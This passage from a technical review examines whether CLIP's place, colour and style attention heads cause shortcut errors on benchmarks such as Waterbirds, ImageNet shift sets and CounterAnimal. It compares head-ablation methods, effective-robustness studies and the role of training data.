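| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

In ViT-L/14, ablation alone gained 7.3 points and strengthening alone gained 28.4. Adding ablation to strengthening gained another 1.7 points. The pattern is much the same in ViT-H/14, but in ViT-B/16 ablation still added 6.0 points. Most of the improvement in the two larger models therefore comes from adding information about the class, and little comes from removing the heads that the method associates with errors.

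Strengthening one head can correct an error that another head caused, so the gain from strengthening doesn't show that the background was harmless. In the invented example with one object head and one place head, the bird on land had +0.020 from the object head and −0.025 from the place head. Doubling the object head's share changes the margin from −0.005 to +0.015 and corrects the error, although the place head still contributes −0.025. The accuracy of the full method is therefore weak evidence about which heads caused the errors, and the row for ablation alone is more relevant.

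The choice of heads to strengthen matters more than the wording of the phrases. Applying the same procedure to random heads reduced ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy to 15.2%. Adding the text-derived directions to the whole image vector instead of to selected heads gave 45.2%, barely better than the unaltered model. Across three sets of phrases, ViT-L/14 averaged 74.4% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. ViT-H/14 varied more, averaging 66.7% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

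Yeo and colleagues also tried the method with group labels predicted by CLIP. Worst-group accuracy was 75.5% in ViT-L/14 and 73.7% in ViT-H/14, slightly above the results with true labels. Worse labels seem unlikely to help, so differences of one or two points between these methods probably mean little. In ViT-B/16, the predicted labels gave 61.8%, 11.5 points below the result with true labels. The need for labelled groups is therefore a smaller obstacle for the larger models, at least when CLIP can recognise the cue reliably.

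In the *Locate then Correct* preprint's Waterbirds results, the closest competing training-free method scored 73.3% with ViT-L/14, 1.3 points below the full method. This doesn't support the abstract's general claim of a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other training-free methods.

### Cue heads and association heads

Yeo and colleagues claim in their preprint that one head can recognise a background while another links it to a kind of bird. For example, a cue head provides the information that the picture contains water, and an association head links water to waterbirds. The claim is surprising because they began by assuming that every important head encodes either the class or the cue.

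To separate cue heads from association heads, Yeo and colleagues asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird. They took the heads that contributed most to correct answers as the cue heads. In ViT-B/16, the most important cue head was in the last layer, whereas the main head associated with errors about the bird was one layer earlier. Ablating the cue heads reduced CLIP's ability to name the background much more than ablating the association heads did. In a harder test, CLIP had to identify the bird and background together, using captions such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Ablating the association heads caused only a small loss there too. Yeo and colleagues infer that these heads carry only the link between the bird and the scene, not either one separately.

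If this is right, ablating heads based on their labels removes too much. Someone who deletes a head because it is labelled "Tranquil boating on a lake" may erase CLIP's information about the scene, when the error came from a wrong inference about the bird. This does no harm if the only task is to classify birds, but it would matter in a system that also had to describe or search for scenes.

The comparison is partly circular because Yeo and colleagues chose the cue heads that contributed most to naming the background, so removing them should hurt that task most. The small loss from removing the association heads can also be explained by how few there are. In ViT-L/14 the method selects only one head for ablation, and the other heads may carry enough of the same information to make up for its loss. A fairer test would compare removing the association heads with removing the same number of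 other heads that have an equally large direct effect.

Some evidence doesn't depend on ablation. Yeo and colleagues generated captions for the images and used SHAP, which divides a score among its inputs, to find which caption words matched the output of each set of heads. In ViT-L/14, the top words for the cue heads all described habitat, such as "forest", "bamboo" and "beach". The top words for the association head were a mixture of bird and habitat words, with "beak", "warbler", "gull" and "tern" ranked above "bamboo", "lake" and "forest". In ViT-H/14, the average importance for the association heads was 18 for words about the bird and 25 for words about the background, compared with 35 and 7 for the class heads.

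These mixtures fit the idea of an association head, but also that of an ordinary object head that is sometimes wrong. The right and wrong images show different birds, and the wrong ones may include more birds that are hard to classify against any background. A head that responds badly to such birds would rank first in many wrong images even if it did not respond to the scene. Pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds and checking whether the head's share of the margin changes would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does this, "association head" is only a plausible interpretation of heads that the method found through errors.

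### What the labels of these heads look like

Yeo and colleagues ran TextSpan on the heads they found. The table gives the top association head and the top cue head in each model, with two of the five descriptions for each head.

| Model | Association head | Cue head |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | L10.H10: "Peaceful rural farmland"; "Serene garden pond" | L11.H6: "Photo taken in Namib Desert"; "A photo of Monaco" |
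| ViT-L/14 | L23.H14: "An image with dogs"; "Majestic soaring birds" | L22.H2: "Urban park greenery"; "Urban subway station" |
| ViT-H/14 | L30.H11: "calming riverbank scene"; "Sandy beach shores" | L28.H11: "A bamboo"; "A picture of a baby" |

ViT-L/14 provides the clearest support for this view. The head most closely associated with errors has descriptions of dogs, birds, fish, bikes and boats, so someone looking for place heads would not choose it. The head that contributes most to identifying the background is L22.H2, which Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled "Locations". That label is accurate, but by this method the head is not the main source of the errors.

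In ViT-B/16, the association head and the cue head both have descriptions of places, so their labels don't distinguish them. In ViT-H/14, the association head has a clear scene label, but the cue head's descriptions include a baby, Italian vineyards and soap bubbles. The preprint describes the cue heads' labels as fully aligned with their role, which seems too generous for this one. The main class head in ViT-H/14 is also hard to recognise from its descriptions, which are mostly about textures, including polka dots and zebra stripes.

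Another class head in ViT-H/14 is L31.H13, whose top caption words are mainly colours, starting with yellow, red and black. The comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified images suggests that this head helps CLIP identify birds, which is plausible because plumage is good evidence of species. Someone trying to remove shortcuts might still delete it because it is labelled as a colour head.

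The same head can also change roles between tasks. Yeo and colleagues repeated their analysis on GenderBias-VL, a set of artificially generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. In that task, ViT-L/14's "Locations" head, L22.H2, was one of the class heads, and its top caption words included "office", "laundry" and "construction". A workplace is evidence of someone's job, so location information, which is a distraction when naming a bird, is useful for naming an occupation. The label is correct in both cases, but whether the head helps or harms depends on the classes, so it can't be predicted from the label alone.

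### Why gender gives a different result

For gender, the cue heads and the association heads were the same. A person could have found the main one in ViT-L/14 from its label, since it had the descriptions "Playful siblings", "A photo of a young person", "Image with three people", "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man".

Choosing heads for ablation by their TextSpan labels also reduced gender bias about as much as choosing them by the method of Yeo and colleagues, who measured the gap in CLIP's accuracy between men and women in the ten most biased occupations. In ViT-L/14, the gap was 54.7 points before any change, 42.7 after ablating heads chosen by label and 43.7 after ablating heads chosen by their method. Ablation and strengthening together reduced it to 18.0.

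Yeo and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that backgrounds behave differently from gender because they fill more of the picture, while gender is a property of the person and takes up less space. The captions may also contribute, since web text often names a person's sex and occupation together but less often mentions both a bird and its habitat. The mismatch between a head's label and the cause of the errors is not a general rule for CLIP. It may be large for place and small for other properties, and these experiments don't establish which pattern colour and style would follow.

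### How consistent the labels are

A study by Madasu and colleagues gives the sceptical view some support, though it did not look for the causes of errors. They scored late heads on how consistent their descriptions were, and the share with a perfect five ranged from 17% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 33% (21 of 64) in the LAION version of ViT-L/14. Most late heads therefore have at least one description that doesn't fit. The descriptions for one head with the theme "Locations" included Monument Valley, Andorra and Fiji, but also a majestic animal and a prairie grouse.

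Even a perfect score can mean little, because some of the themes are very vague. ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data has 13 heads with a score of five, and four of them have the theme "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", which five phrases can easily fit. Three more have the theme "Locations", and two of these, L10.H10 and L11.H6, are in the positions where Yeo and colleagues found their association head and their cue head. Assuming both groups used the same weights, two heads with different roles received identical labels and scores. The main class head, L11.H5, is not among the 13.

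Madasu and colleagues checked their scoring against the judgments of one co-author, who rated 100 descriptions from three models. Agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8). This shows that language models can judge whether a phrase fits a theme about as well as a person can, but it doesn't test whether the phrase describes what the head does.

Another of their experiments does test that, and the result supports the labels. When they disabled the location heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, its accuracy on the country-naming task Country-211 fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while disabling heads for unrelated themes such as animals made little difference. Their list of consistent heads for this model contains only one with the theme "Locations", so much of this drop may come from a single head. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, disabling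 the location heads of a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy only from 87.6% to 87.02%, and disabling the colour heads lowered it to 87.22%.

The label "Locations" can predict which task a head matters for. The sceptics can accept this, because it concerns what the head encodes, not whether that information leads to a wrong class on some other task.

### Effects that pass through later layers

Locate-Then-Correct and TextSpan both measure direct effects, so they miss errors that start earlier in the network and reach the output through later heads. Gandelsman and colleagues studied one such route in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by following the output of individual MLP neurons through all later attention heads to the final vector. They called a neuron's contribution along this route its second-order effect.

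For one neuron, this effect is a sum over later heads and image patches. Each term is the product of the neuron's activation at that patch, the head's attention to that patch, and a fixed vector that depends on the weights of the neuron and the head. Only the first two depend on the image. A head's output is therefore partly a mixture of contributions from many earlier neurons, weighted by attention.

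The neurons with the largest second-order effects are in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention layers that contribute most directly to the output. Each neuron has a sizeable effect on fewer than 2% of images, and Gandelsman and colleagues approximated that effect by a single direction with almost no loss of accuracy.

The texts that best match the neurons' directions show that many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron's texts describe falling snow and a holiday service, and another's describe a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit. If a neuron represents two concepts with the same direction, later heads receive the same signal for both. A head with an accurate label could then still push CLIP towards the wrong class, because the two concepts were already mixed in its input. Ablating that head would remove its contribution to the error, but other heads could still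 pass on the mixed signal.

This is a good reason to doubt that a label on a late head identifies where an error originates. But Gandelsman and colleagues did not trace any background error back to particular neurons, so it is not direct evidence about Waterbirds. Full ablations would include such indirect effects, but self-repair distorts their results, so no single measurement captures a head's full contribution to an error.

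### Finding background heads without labels

*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, CVPR 2026) uses full ablations and no text descriptions. It scores each head by how much the head makes a model's predictions depend on the background. The method requires correctly classified images but no background labels.

For each image, the method first finds a small region that is enough to preserve the model's prediction when the rest becomes a uniform colour. It treats this region, set to 35% of the pixels, as the foreground. It then measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the background disappears. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69. The score of a head h is the average drop in this quantity when h is switched off:

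score(h) = average over images of (background effect with h − background effect without h)

Finally, the method removes the 16 heads with the highest scores. Scoring is slow because it runs the model twice per image for every head. With 384 heads, that is 768 runs per image, and the formula of Maliha and Hougen gives a total of 1,021.

On Waterbirds, removing these heads from InternVL2-26B raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 86.2% and average accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%. The rankings were stable, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between runs on different images. Of the 16 heads removed, four were in the first four blocks, eight in blocks 5 to 12 and four in later blocks. Removing only the middle group reduced dependence on the background most. A search limited to the last few layers, where direct effects are largest, could miss such heads.

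The results are not directly about zero-shot CLIP. The other family of models that Maliha and Hougen tested, InternVL2 and LLaVA, uses a language model to process the image features and give the class as text. Heads in these models could affect the answer in ways that a sum of direct effects doesn't capture.

The definition of foreground is also questionable, because the method finds the region on which the model's prediction depends, and that may not be the object. If a model recognises a waterbird mainly by the water, the method could label a patch of water as foreground and give a low score to heads that respond to it. It would then miss the strongest shortcuts. The large gain on Waterbirds suggests that the method still finds many harmful heads, but an outline of the actual bird would better support the claim that a head depends on the background.

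### The re-run of the label-based ablation

When Yeo and colleagues repeated the ablation of place heads chosen by TextSpan labels, ViT-L/14 reached 61.8% worst-group accuracy, well below the 72.9% in the original study. The table compares both studies' results before and after the ablation.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
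| Re-run | 49.7 → 62.3 | 44.5 → 61.8 | 50.3 → 58.7 |

In the re-run, the gain was 12.6 points in ViT-B/16 and 8.4 in ViT-H/14, both slightly larger than in the original. It was smaller only in ViT-L/14, at 17.3 points instead of 25.2. That gap looks like a failure to replicate, but the results for the other two models suggest otherwise.

Different baselines explain a little of this gap. The unaltered ViT-L/14 scored 3.2 points lower in the re-run, which leaves about eight points unexplained. The unaltered ViT-H/14 scored 13.1 points higher in the re-run. The choice of heads can't explain that difference because no heads had been ablated, so the two groups must have differed in their prompts, model weights or image preparation. Yeo and colleagues used the template "A photo of a [class]", and a different wording could have changed the scores.

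Hand labelling is the most likely reason for the rest of the difference between the results. There is no list of the heads in the original ablation, so anyone repeating it has to decide again which descriptions count as places. A single head can have a large effect in ViT-L/14, and including or leaving out one borderline head might change the result by several points. Yeo and colleagues also ran the label-based ablation as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to look for the best set of heads. On this evidence, the method works in all three models, but the original gain in ViT-L/14 is probably at the high end of what another person would get.

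### Why imperfect labels can still be useful

Defenders of labels can point to the same re-run, in which choosing heads by their descriptions improved worst-group accuracy in every model without any information about which Waterbirds images CLIP gets wrong. In ViT-L/14, ablating the heads chosen this way gave 61.8%, compared with 51.8% for ablating the head that Locate-Then-Correct selected. In the other two models, the two kinds of ablation were within two points of each other. The full method's large advantage comes from strengthening the class heads, which could in principle be combined with label-based ablation.

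The ablation results count against the stronger form of the sceptical view, which holds that the errors come only from association heads and that the place labels in ViT-L/14 point to heads that merely recognise the scene. If that were true, ablating the labelled heads should have done little, but it gained 17 points or more in both studies. The simplest explanation is that cue heads also contribute directly to the choice between "waterbird" and "landbird", perhaps because the class names mention water and land. Association heads may add to the error, but they don't seem to account for most of it.

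The weaker form of the view, that a label can't establish that a head causes a particular error, is better supported. Heads with the same label can have different roles, and one head can help in one task and harm in another. A label is still a reasonable guide to what a head encodes, and so to which heads are worth testing. Testing the effect directly is feasible for a model of moderate size, as the one-by-one ablations in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* show. Removing all the harmful heads together improved retrieval further, although the paper had selected them by testing each head separately, without using labels. The same approach would work for a shortlist of place, colour or style heads if the test images included cases where the cue and the class conflict.

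## The view that broad training data makes CLIP robust and shortcuts explain few errors

CLIP does especially badly on Waterbirds, but on most other unusual images it does far better than earlier classifiers. This has led to the view that its behaviour under distribution shift depends mainly on what its training data covers. The evidence for this view comes mostly from measuring accuracy, not from examining attention heads. If this view is right, the place, colour and style heads mostly supply useful or harmless context, and shortcuts cause few errors.

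OpenAI made an early version of the argument in *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, comparing a standard classifier to a student who has studied only the questions from past years' exams. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet, which raise its test score without making it better at recognising objects. Zero-shot CLIP has not trained on the benchmark, so it can't "cheat" in this way. Radford and colleagues make the same argument but add in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation if its training data and the test data share it.

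### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ImageNet usually also does better on shifted versions of it, so higher accuracy on shifted images may only reflect a better model overall. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, therefore use a measure that Taori and colleagues had proposed, called effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on shifted images above what its accuracy on the original test set predicts. To get the prediction, they take many models trained on ImageNet and fit a curve β, which gives the usual shifted accuracy for each level of ImageNet accuracy. For a new model f,

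effective robustness(f) = shifted accuracy(f) − β(ImageNet accuracy(f))

A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected in the same way as the original. CLIP loses only 6, so its effective robustness there is about 6 points.

### The 2021 comparison with a ResNet-101

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot model, a ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so the difference in their accuracy on a shifted dataset is roughly CLIP's effective robustness.

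| Accuracy (%) | Content | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
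| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fool a ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet-A includes only photographs for which ResNet-50 models gave the correct class a probability below 15%. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network, so it was bound to do badly on them. CLIP's score of 77.1% still shows that it makes different mistakes from the ResNets. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R also cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which probably explains why CLIP scores higher on them than on ImageNet.

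ObjectNet is the most relevant test set for place cues because its random backgrounds break the usual link between an object and its surroundings. A model that relied heavily on the scene should do badly on it, and CLIP scored more than twice as high as the ResNet-101. But ObjectNet also varies object rotation and camera viewpoint, so the gain may have little to do with backgrounds.

CLIP's scores don't seem to come from having seen the test images. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a dataset's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. They found no overlap with ObjectNet.

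Another of their experiments fits the cheating argument well. They kept CLIP's image encoder but replaced the text-based classifier with one fitted to ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet but rose by 5.8 on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet.

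The image encoder was the same in both cases, so the attention heads produced the same outputs for each image. Only the class weights changed, which altered how each head's output affects the margin. A place or style head that is harmless with text-derived weights could therefore cause errors with weights fitted to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues asked whether the extra accuracy came from exploiting spurious correlations and said they had no confident answer.

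### Which part of CLIP's training makes it robust

Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and an ordinary classifier that might explain CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, learning from captions, the contrastive loss, and the text prompts at test time.

To test the effect of captions, they needed images with both class labels and real accompanying text. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags, which included the class name for 94% of the images. On this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, they trained one ResNet-50 on the text with CLIP's method and another on the labels as an ordinary classifier. Both followed roughly the same line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's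 CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, so what that encoder had learned from 400 million captions was not enough to reproduce CLIP's robustness.

Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, using almost no language to train a model on YFCC-15M, a dataset known to produce robust CLIP models. It contains nearly 15 million Flickr images with captions. They started with a vision transformer trained on the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it to classify the 11% of images whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

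The remaining factors made little difference. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. For dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies, which found that training on a random subset of the images lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that effective robustness depends almost entirely on the distribution of training images, and that captions help because they make it easy to assemble a varied dataset.

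*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) confirms part of this with other models. OpenCLIP's zero-shot models are robust to the ImageNet shifts, unlike CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

If broad training data makes CLIP robust, CLIP should also do poorly on kinds of images that are missing from that data. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, zero-shot CLIP scored only 88%, below a simple classifier trained on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like these digits. They call it "a naive assumption" that a large enough dataset will cover everything. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was mostly on natural shifts, and that CLIP generally did no better on the other tests. Both results can be explained without shortcuts, because a model can fail on unfamiliar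 images just because it hasn't learned what they look like.

### What the controlled experiments can't show

Fang and colleagues give good evidence that captions alone don't make a model robust. They attribute robustness to the training distribution, but their experiments don't show which of its properties matter. ImageNet and YFCC differ in who took the photographs, what they show and how people selected them. Fang and colleagues describe YFCC as more diverse, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity while holding the rest fixed.

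*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP models trained only on natural images with models that also saw several other kinds of picture, but not the kind used for testing. The added variety raised accuracy on unseen classes of sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, but accuracy on paintings stayed at about 34%. Variety therefore seems to help, but models that had seen similar examples still did better.

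The models in the controlled comparisons are also weak. The best version trained on ImageNet-Captions text scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas the CLIP models with well-studied place and colour heads score over 70% on ImageNet. Small models may not have developed such heads. Training a model of CLIP's full size for each condition would have been very expensive, but without those models the conclusion about large models is an extrapolation.

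The effective robustness measure favours CLIP in one respect. ImageNet models are trained on ImageNet, which gives them an advantage on its test set that they don't have on the shifted sets. CLIP was trained on neither ImageNet nor the shifted sets, so part of its effective robustness may reflect the ImageNet models' advantage rather than anything special about how CLIP handles a shift. *Interpreting CLIP* mentions work from 2023 that used YFCC-15M as well as ImageNet as a starting point, which reduces the measure's dependence on ImageNet.

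For the question about heads, the more important limitation is that none of these experiments varied a cue such as the background. Fang and colleagues measured total accuracy on each shifted set. Broad training data could have raised that accuracy by weakening the background's influence, or by teaching the model to recognise objects from more angles while the background mattered as much as before.

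### Newer models

Later models have far exceeded the 2021 results. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) compares several model families at the same size and resolution. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are Google models that classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. MetaCLIP and DFN follow CLIP more closely but use training pairs selected in different ways.

| Accuracy (%), ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
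|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 55.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 70.2 | 62.3 | 56.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 72.4 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| DFN | 76.2 | 68.2 | 63.2 |
| SigLIP | 76.2 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 78.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 |

DFN and SigLIP have the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP is 7.5 points better on ObjectNet. Data selection may explain the gap. Tschannen and colleagues point out that DFN was trained on pairs selected by a filter network fine-tuned on ImageNet and other datasets. Such a filter probably favours pictures that look like ImageNet's, which would help more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet. The two models also differ in their loss function and source data, so this is not a controlled comparison.

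Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on misleading images, including ImageNet-A. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all their classification tests, and they suggest, without testing it, that more varied or better-targeted training data is the reason. CLIP models fine-tuned to resist tiny changes to the pixels scored only 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below standard CLIP, so the fine-tuning had made them worse at handling a different kind of difficult image.

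More data of the same kind seems to help little. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four ViT-L/14 models that differ in their training data and finds minimal benefit from a much larger but less selective MetaCLIP dataset. On ImageNet-R, the four models failed on 6.3% to 9.5% of images. All four trained on huge web collections that contain plenty of art, so they may have passed the point at which more of it helps. These results therefore don't show that training data is unimportant for artistic images.

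*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence against the claim that robustness depends almost entirely on training data. It used the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs throughout and changed only the training recipe. Five changes, including larger batches, a higher final resolution and a different way of encoding position, raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points in total. They raised the average over six test sets, five of them shifted versions of ImageNet, by 5.0 points. Cropping, recolouring and flipping the training images then added another 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

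As a model improves, its accuracy on harder test sets often rises faster than its accuracy on ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues report average accuracy, not effective robustness, so it is hard to say how much of the 5.0 points exceeds this trend. Random cropping and recolouring also arguably broaden the training distribution, since they give the model more varied images without new photographs. Even so, Fang and colleagues probably overstated their case when they gave everything other than data a "small or non-existent role".

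*CLIMP* (2026) claims that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. Its models use Mamba networks instead of transformers and train on 12 million image-text pairs. On ImageNet-O, they beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger. But ImageNet-O tests how a model handles objects outside ImageNet's classes, and averaged over five test sets, the best *CLIMP* model beat the best comparable transformer by only 2.0 points. The result also doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, who argued that the kind of data matters rather than the amount.

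### Why a high average can hide a shortcut

Average accuracy is a poor test for shortcuts when few images contain a misleading cue. Suppose, for illustration, that the background conflicts with the class in 2% of images, and that accuracy on those images drops from 75% to 25%. Average accuracy falls by only one point, to 74%. The ViT-L/14 that Gandelsman and colleagues studied, for example, does well on ImageNet but did slightly worse than chance on landbirds pictured over water.

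Other breakdowns also reveal failures behind a good average. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) lets models answer with a set of possible classes and checks how often the set contains the right one. On ImageNet-Sketch, models from six training datasets included the right class for 84% to 87% of images, but each model had at least one class that it never included when it was the right answer. The paper groups images by class alone, not by class and cue, so shortcuts need not be the cause. A similar gap appeared on ordinary photographs of cars, because some kinds of car are much harder to tell apart than others.

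*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) is the most detailed study of individual cues. It compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on photographs labelled by the factor that varies, such as colour, pose or background. At the same overall accuracy, CLIP models did better on six of the ten factors, including colour and texture, and worse on pose and on partly visible objects. They followed the same trend as the ImageNet models on background, so CLIP's broad training data gave it no special advantage for the cue at issue in Waterbirds.

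All the models did about as well on images with unusual backgrounds as on the whole set, so backgrounds may not have caused many errors. Tu and colleagues suggest that training data contains enough varied backgrounds to teach models to focus on the object. However, these were ordinary ImageNet photographs, and an unusual background is a weaker test than one associated with a rival class, such as a lake behind a landbird.

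Tu and colleagues also found that the data source matters. At the same overall accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's data did better on background and pose than those trained on LAION, while the LAION models did better on shape. Models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs all followed the same trend. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise found that models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered public dataset, relied less on the background.

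An invented example shows why the amount of data might matter so little. Suppose that 90% of a dataset's waterbirds and 5% of its landbirds appear on water. A water scene is then 18 times as likely with a waterbird as with a landbird, so using the scene helps a model match images to captions. Making the dataset a thousand times larger in the same proportions adds many waterbirds on land, but the scene remains just as informative. To remove the shortcut, the dataset would need a higher proportion of unusual combinations, not just more examples of them. A larger dataset can still help the model learn to recognise the birds themselves, so that it relies on the scene only when the bird is small or blurred.

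The explanation from data is compatible with the view that cue heads cause errors, because tracing a shortcut to the training data can't rule out that the model uses it. The link between scene and class comes from the data, and the network may apply it in those heads.

Relying on a cue can also improve benchmark accuracy. If gulls usually appear by the sea both on the web and in ImageNet-V2, a place head that favours "gull" for sea scenes will raise accuracy on both. Radford and colleagues warned about this in their footnote. High accuracy on a shifted set therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut unless the shift breaks the link between the cue and the class.

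### Whether the failures are rare

Defenders of the data view can accept all this but reply that such conflicts are rare outside constructed tests. Half the birds in the Waterbirds test set are on the wrong background, which is not true of any ordinary collection of bird photographs. The ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that place heads mostly help when the background agrees with the object, as it usually does. *Concept Regions Matter* also attributes the errors in its own tests more to a general lack of robustness than to misleading backgrounds.

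This argument is reasonable for average accuracy on a broad mixture of photographs, but much weaker for a user whose pictures come mostly from the unusual group. An inland rescue centre, for example, might photograph every gull on grass or in a cage. If CLIP relies on the sea to recognise gulls, the conflict between bird and background that affects 2% of images elsewhere would affect nearly all of the centre's, and CLIP's high scores on ImageNet and ObjectNet would be a poor guide to its accuracy there.

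## Whether place causes errors on natural photographs

Every Waterbirds image is a bird pasted onto a background, and the odd look of these composites might account for some of CLIP's errors. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for similar errors in ordinary wildlife photographs. They built CounterAnimal, a set of 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal, in which CLIP recognises an animal much more often against one background than against another. They attribute the difference to the backgrounds, but later studies argue that the photographs also differ in other ways and that backgrounds explain only part of it.

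### How CounterAnimal divides into easy and hard photographs

The photographs come from iNaturalist, where people share pictures of wildlife. Wang and colleagues built the dataset in four steps:

1. They searched for animals that are also ImageNet classes and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs with a wrong label, damaged pixels or more than one kind of animal, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or filled less than half of the picture.
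3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, using 14 types such as snow, grass, water, sky and "human" (for example, an insect on someone's hand).
4. They classified the photographs with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION pairs, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group, and the one with the lowest became its "hard" group.

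For polar bears, the easy background is snow, where this model scored 97.6%, and the hard one is grass, where it scored 70.9%.

Step 4 selects backgrounds by CLIP's accuracy, not by how common they are, although other researchers often describe the two groups as common and uncommon backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, describes the easy photographs as showing animals in their typical habitat and uses the hard ones to test models under an unusual background. The easy background is often the more common one, as it is for polar bears. But for sea lions the easy background is sand and the hard one is water, and for scorpions the easy background is indoors and the hard one is outdoors. Water is not an unusual background for a sea lion, so those photographs may be hard for another reason, such as showing only the animal's head.

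Selecting photographs this way also exaggerates the drop in accuracy for the model used to select them. Each group has about 150 photographs per animal, so a difference of five points could arise by chance, especially between the best and worst of several backgrounds. But chance can't explain most of the pattern. The selecting model's accuracy fell by at least 10 points for each of the 45 animals. A ViT-B/32 trained on OpenAI's data was not used in the selection, but it also did worse on the hard group for 43 of them. Something makes these photographs harder for CLIP models in general, but it may not be the background.

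### How large the drop is

The table shows accuracy averaged over the 45 animals. The last column gives each model's error rate on the hard photographs divided by its error rate on the easy ones.

| Model and training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used for selection) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
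| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
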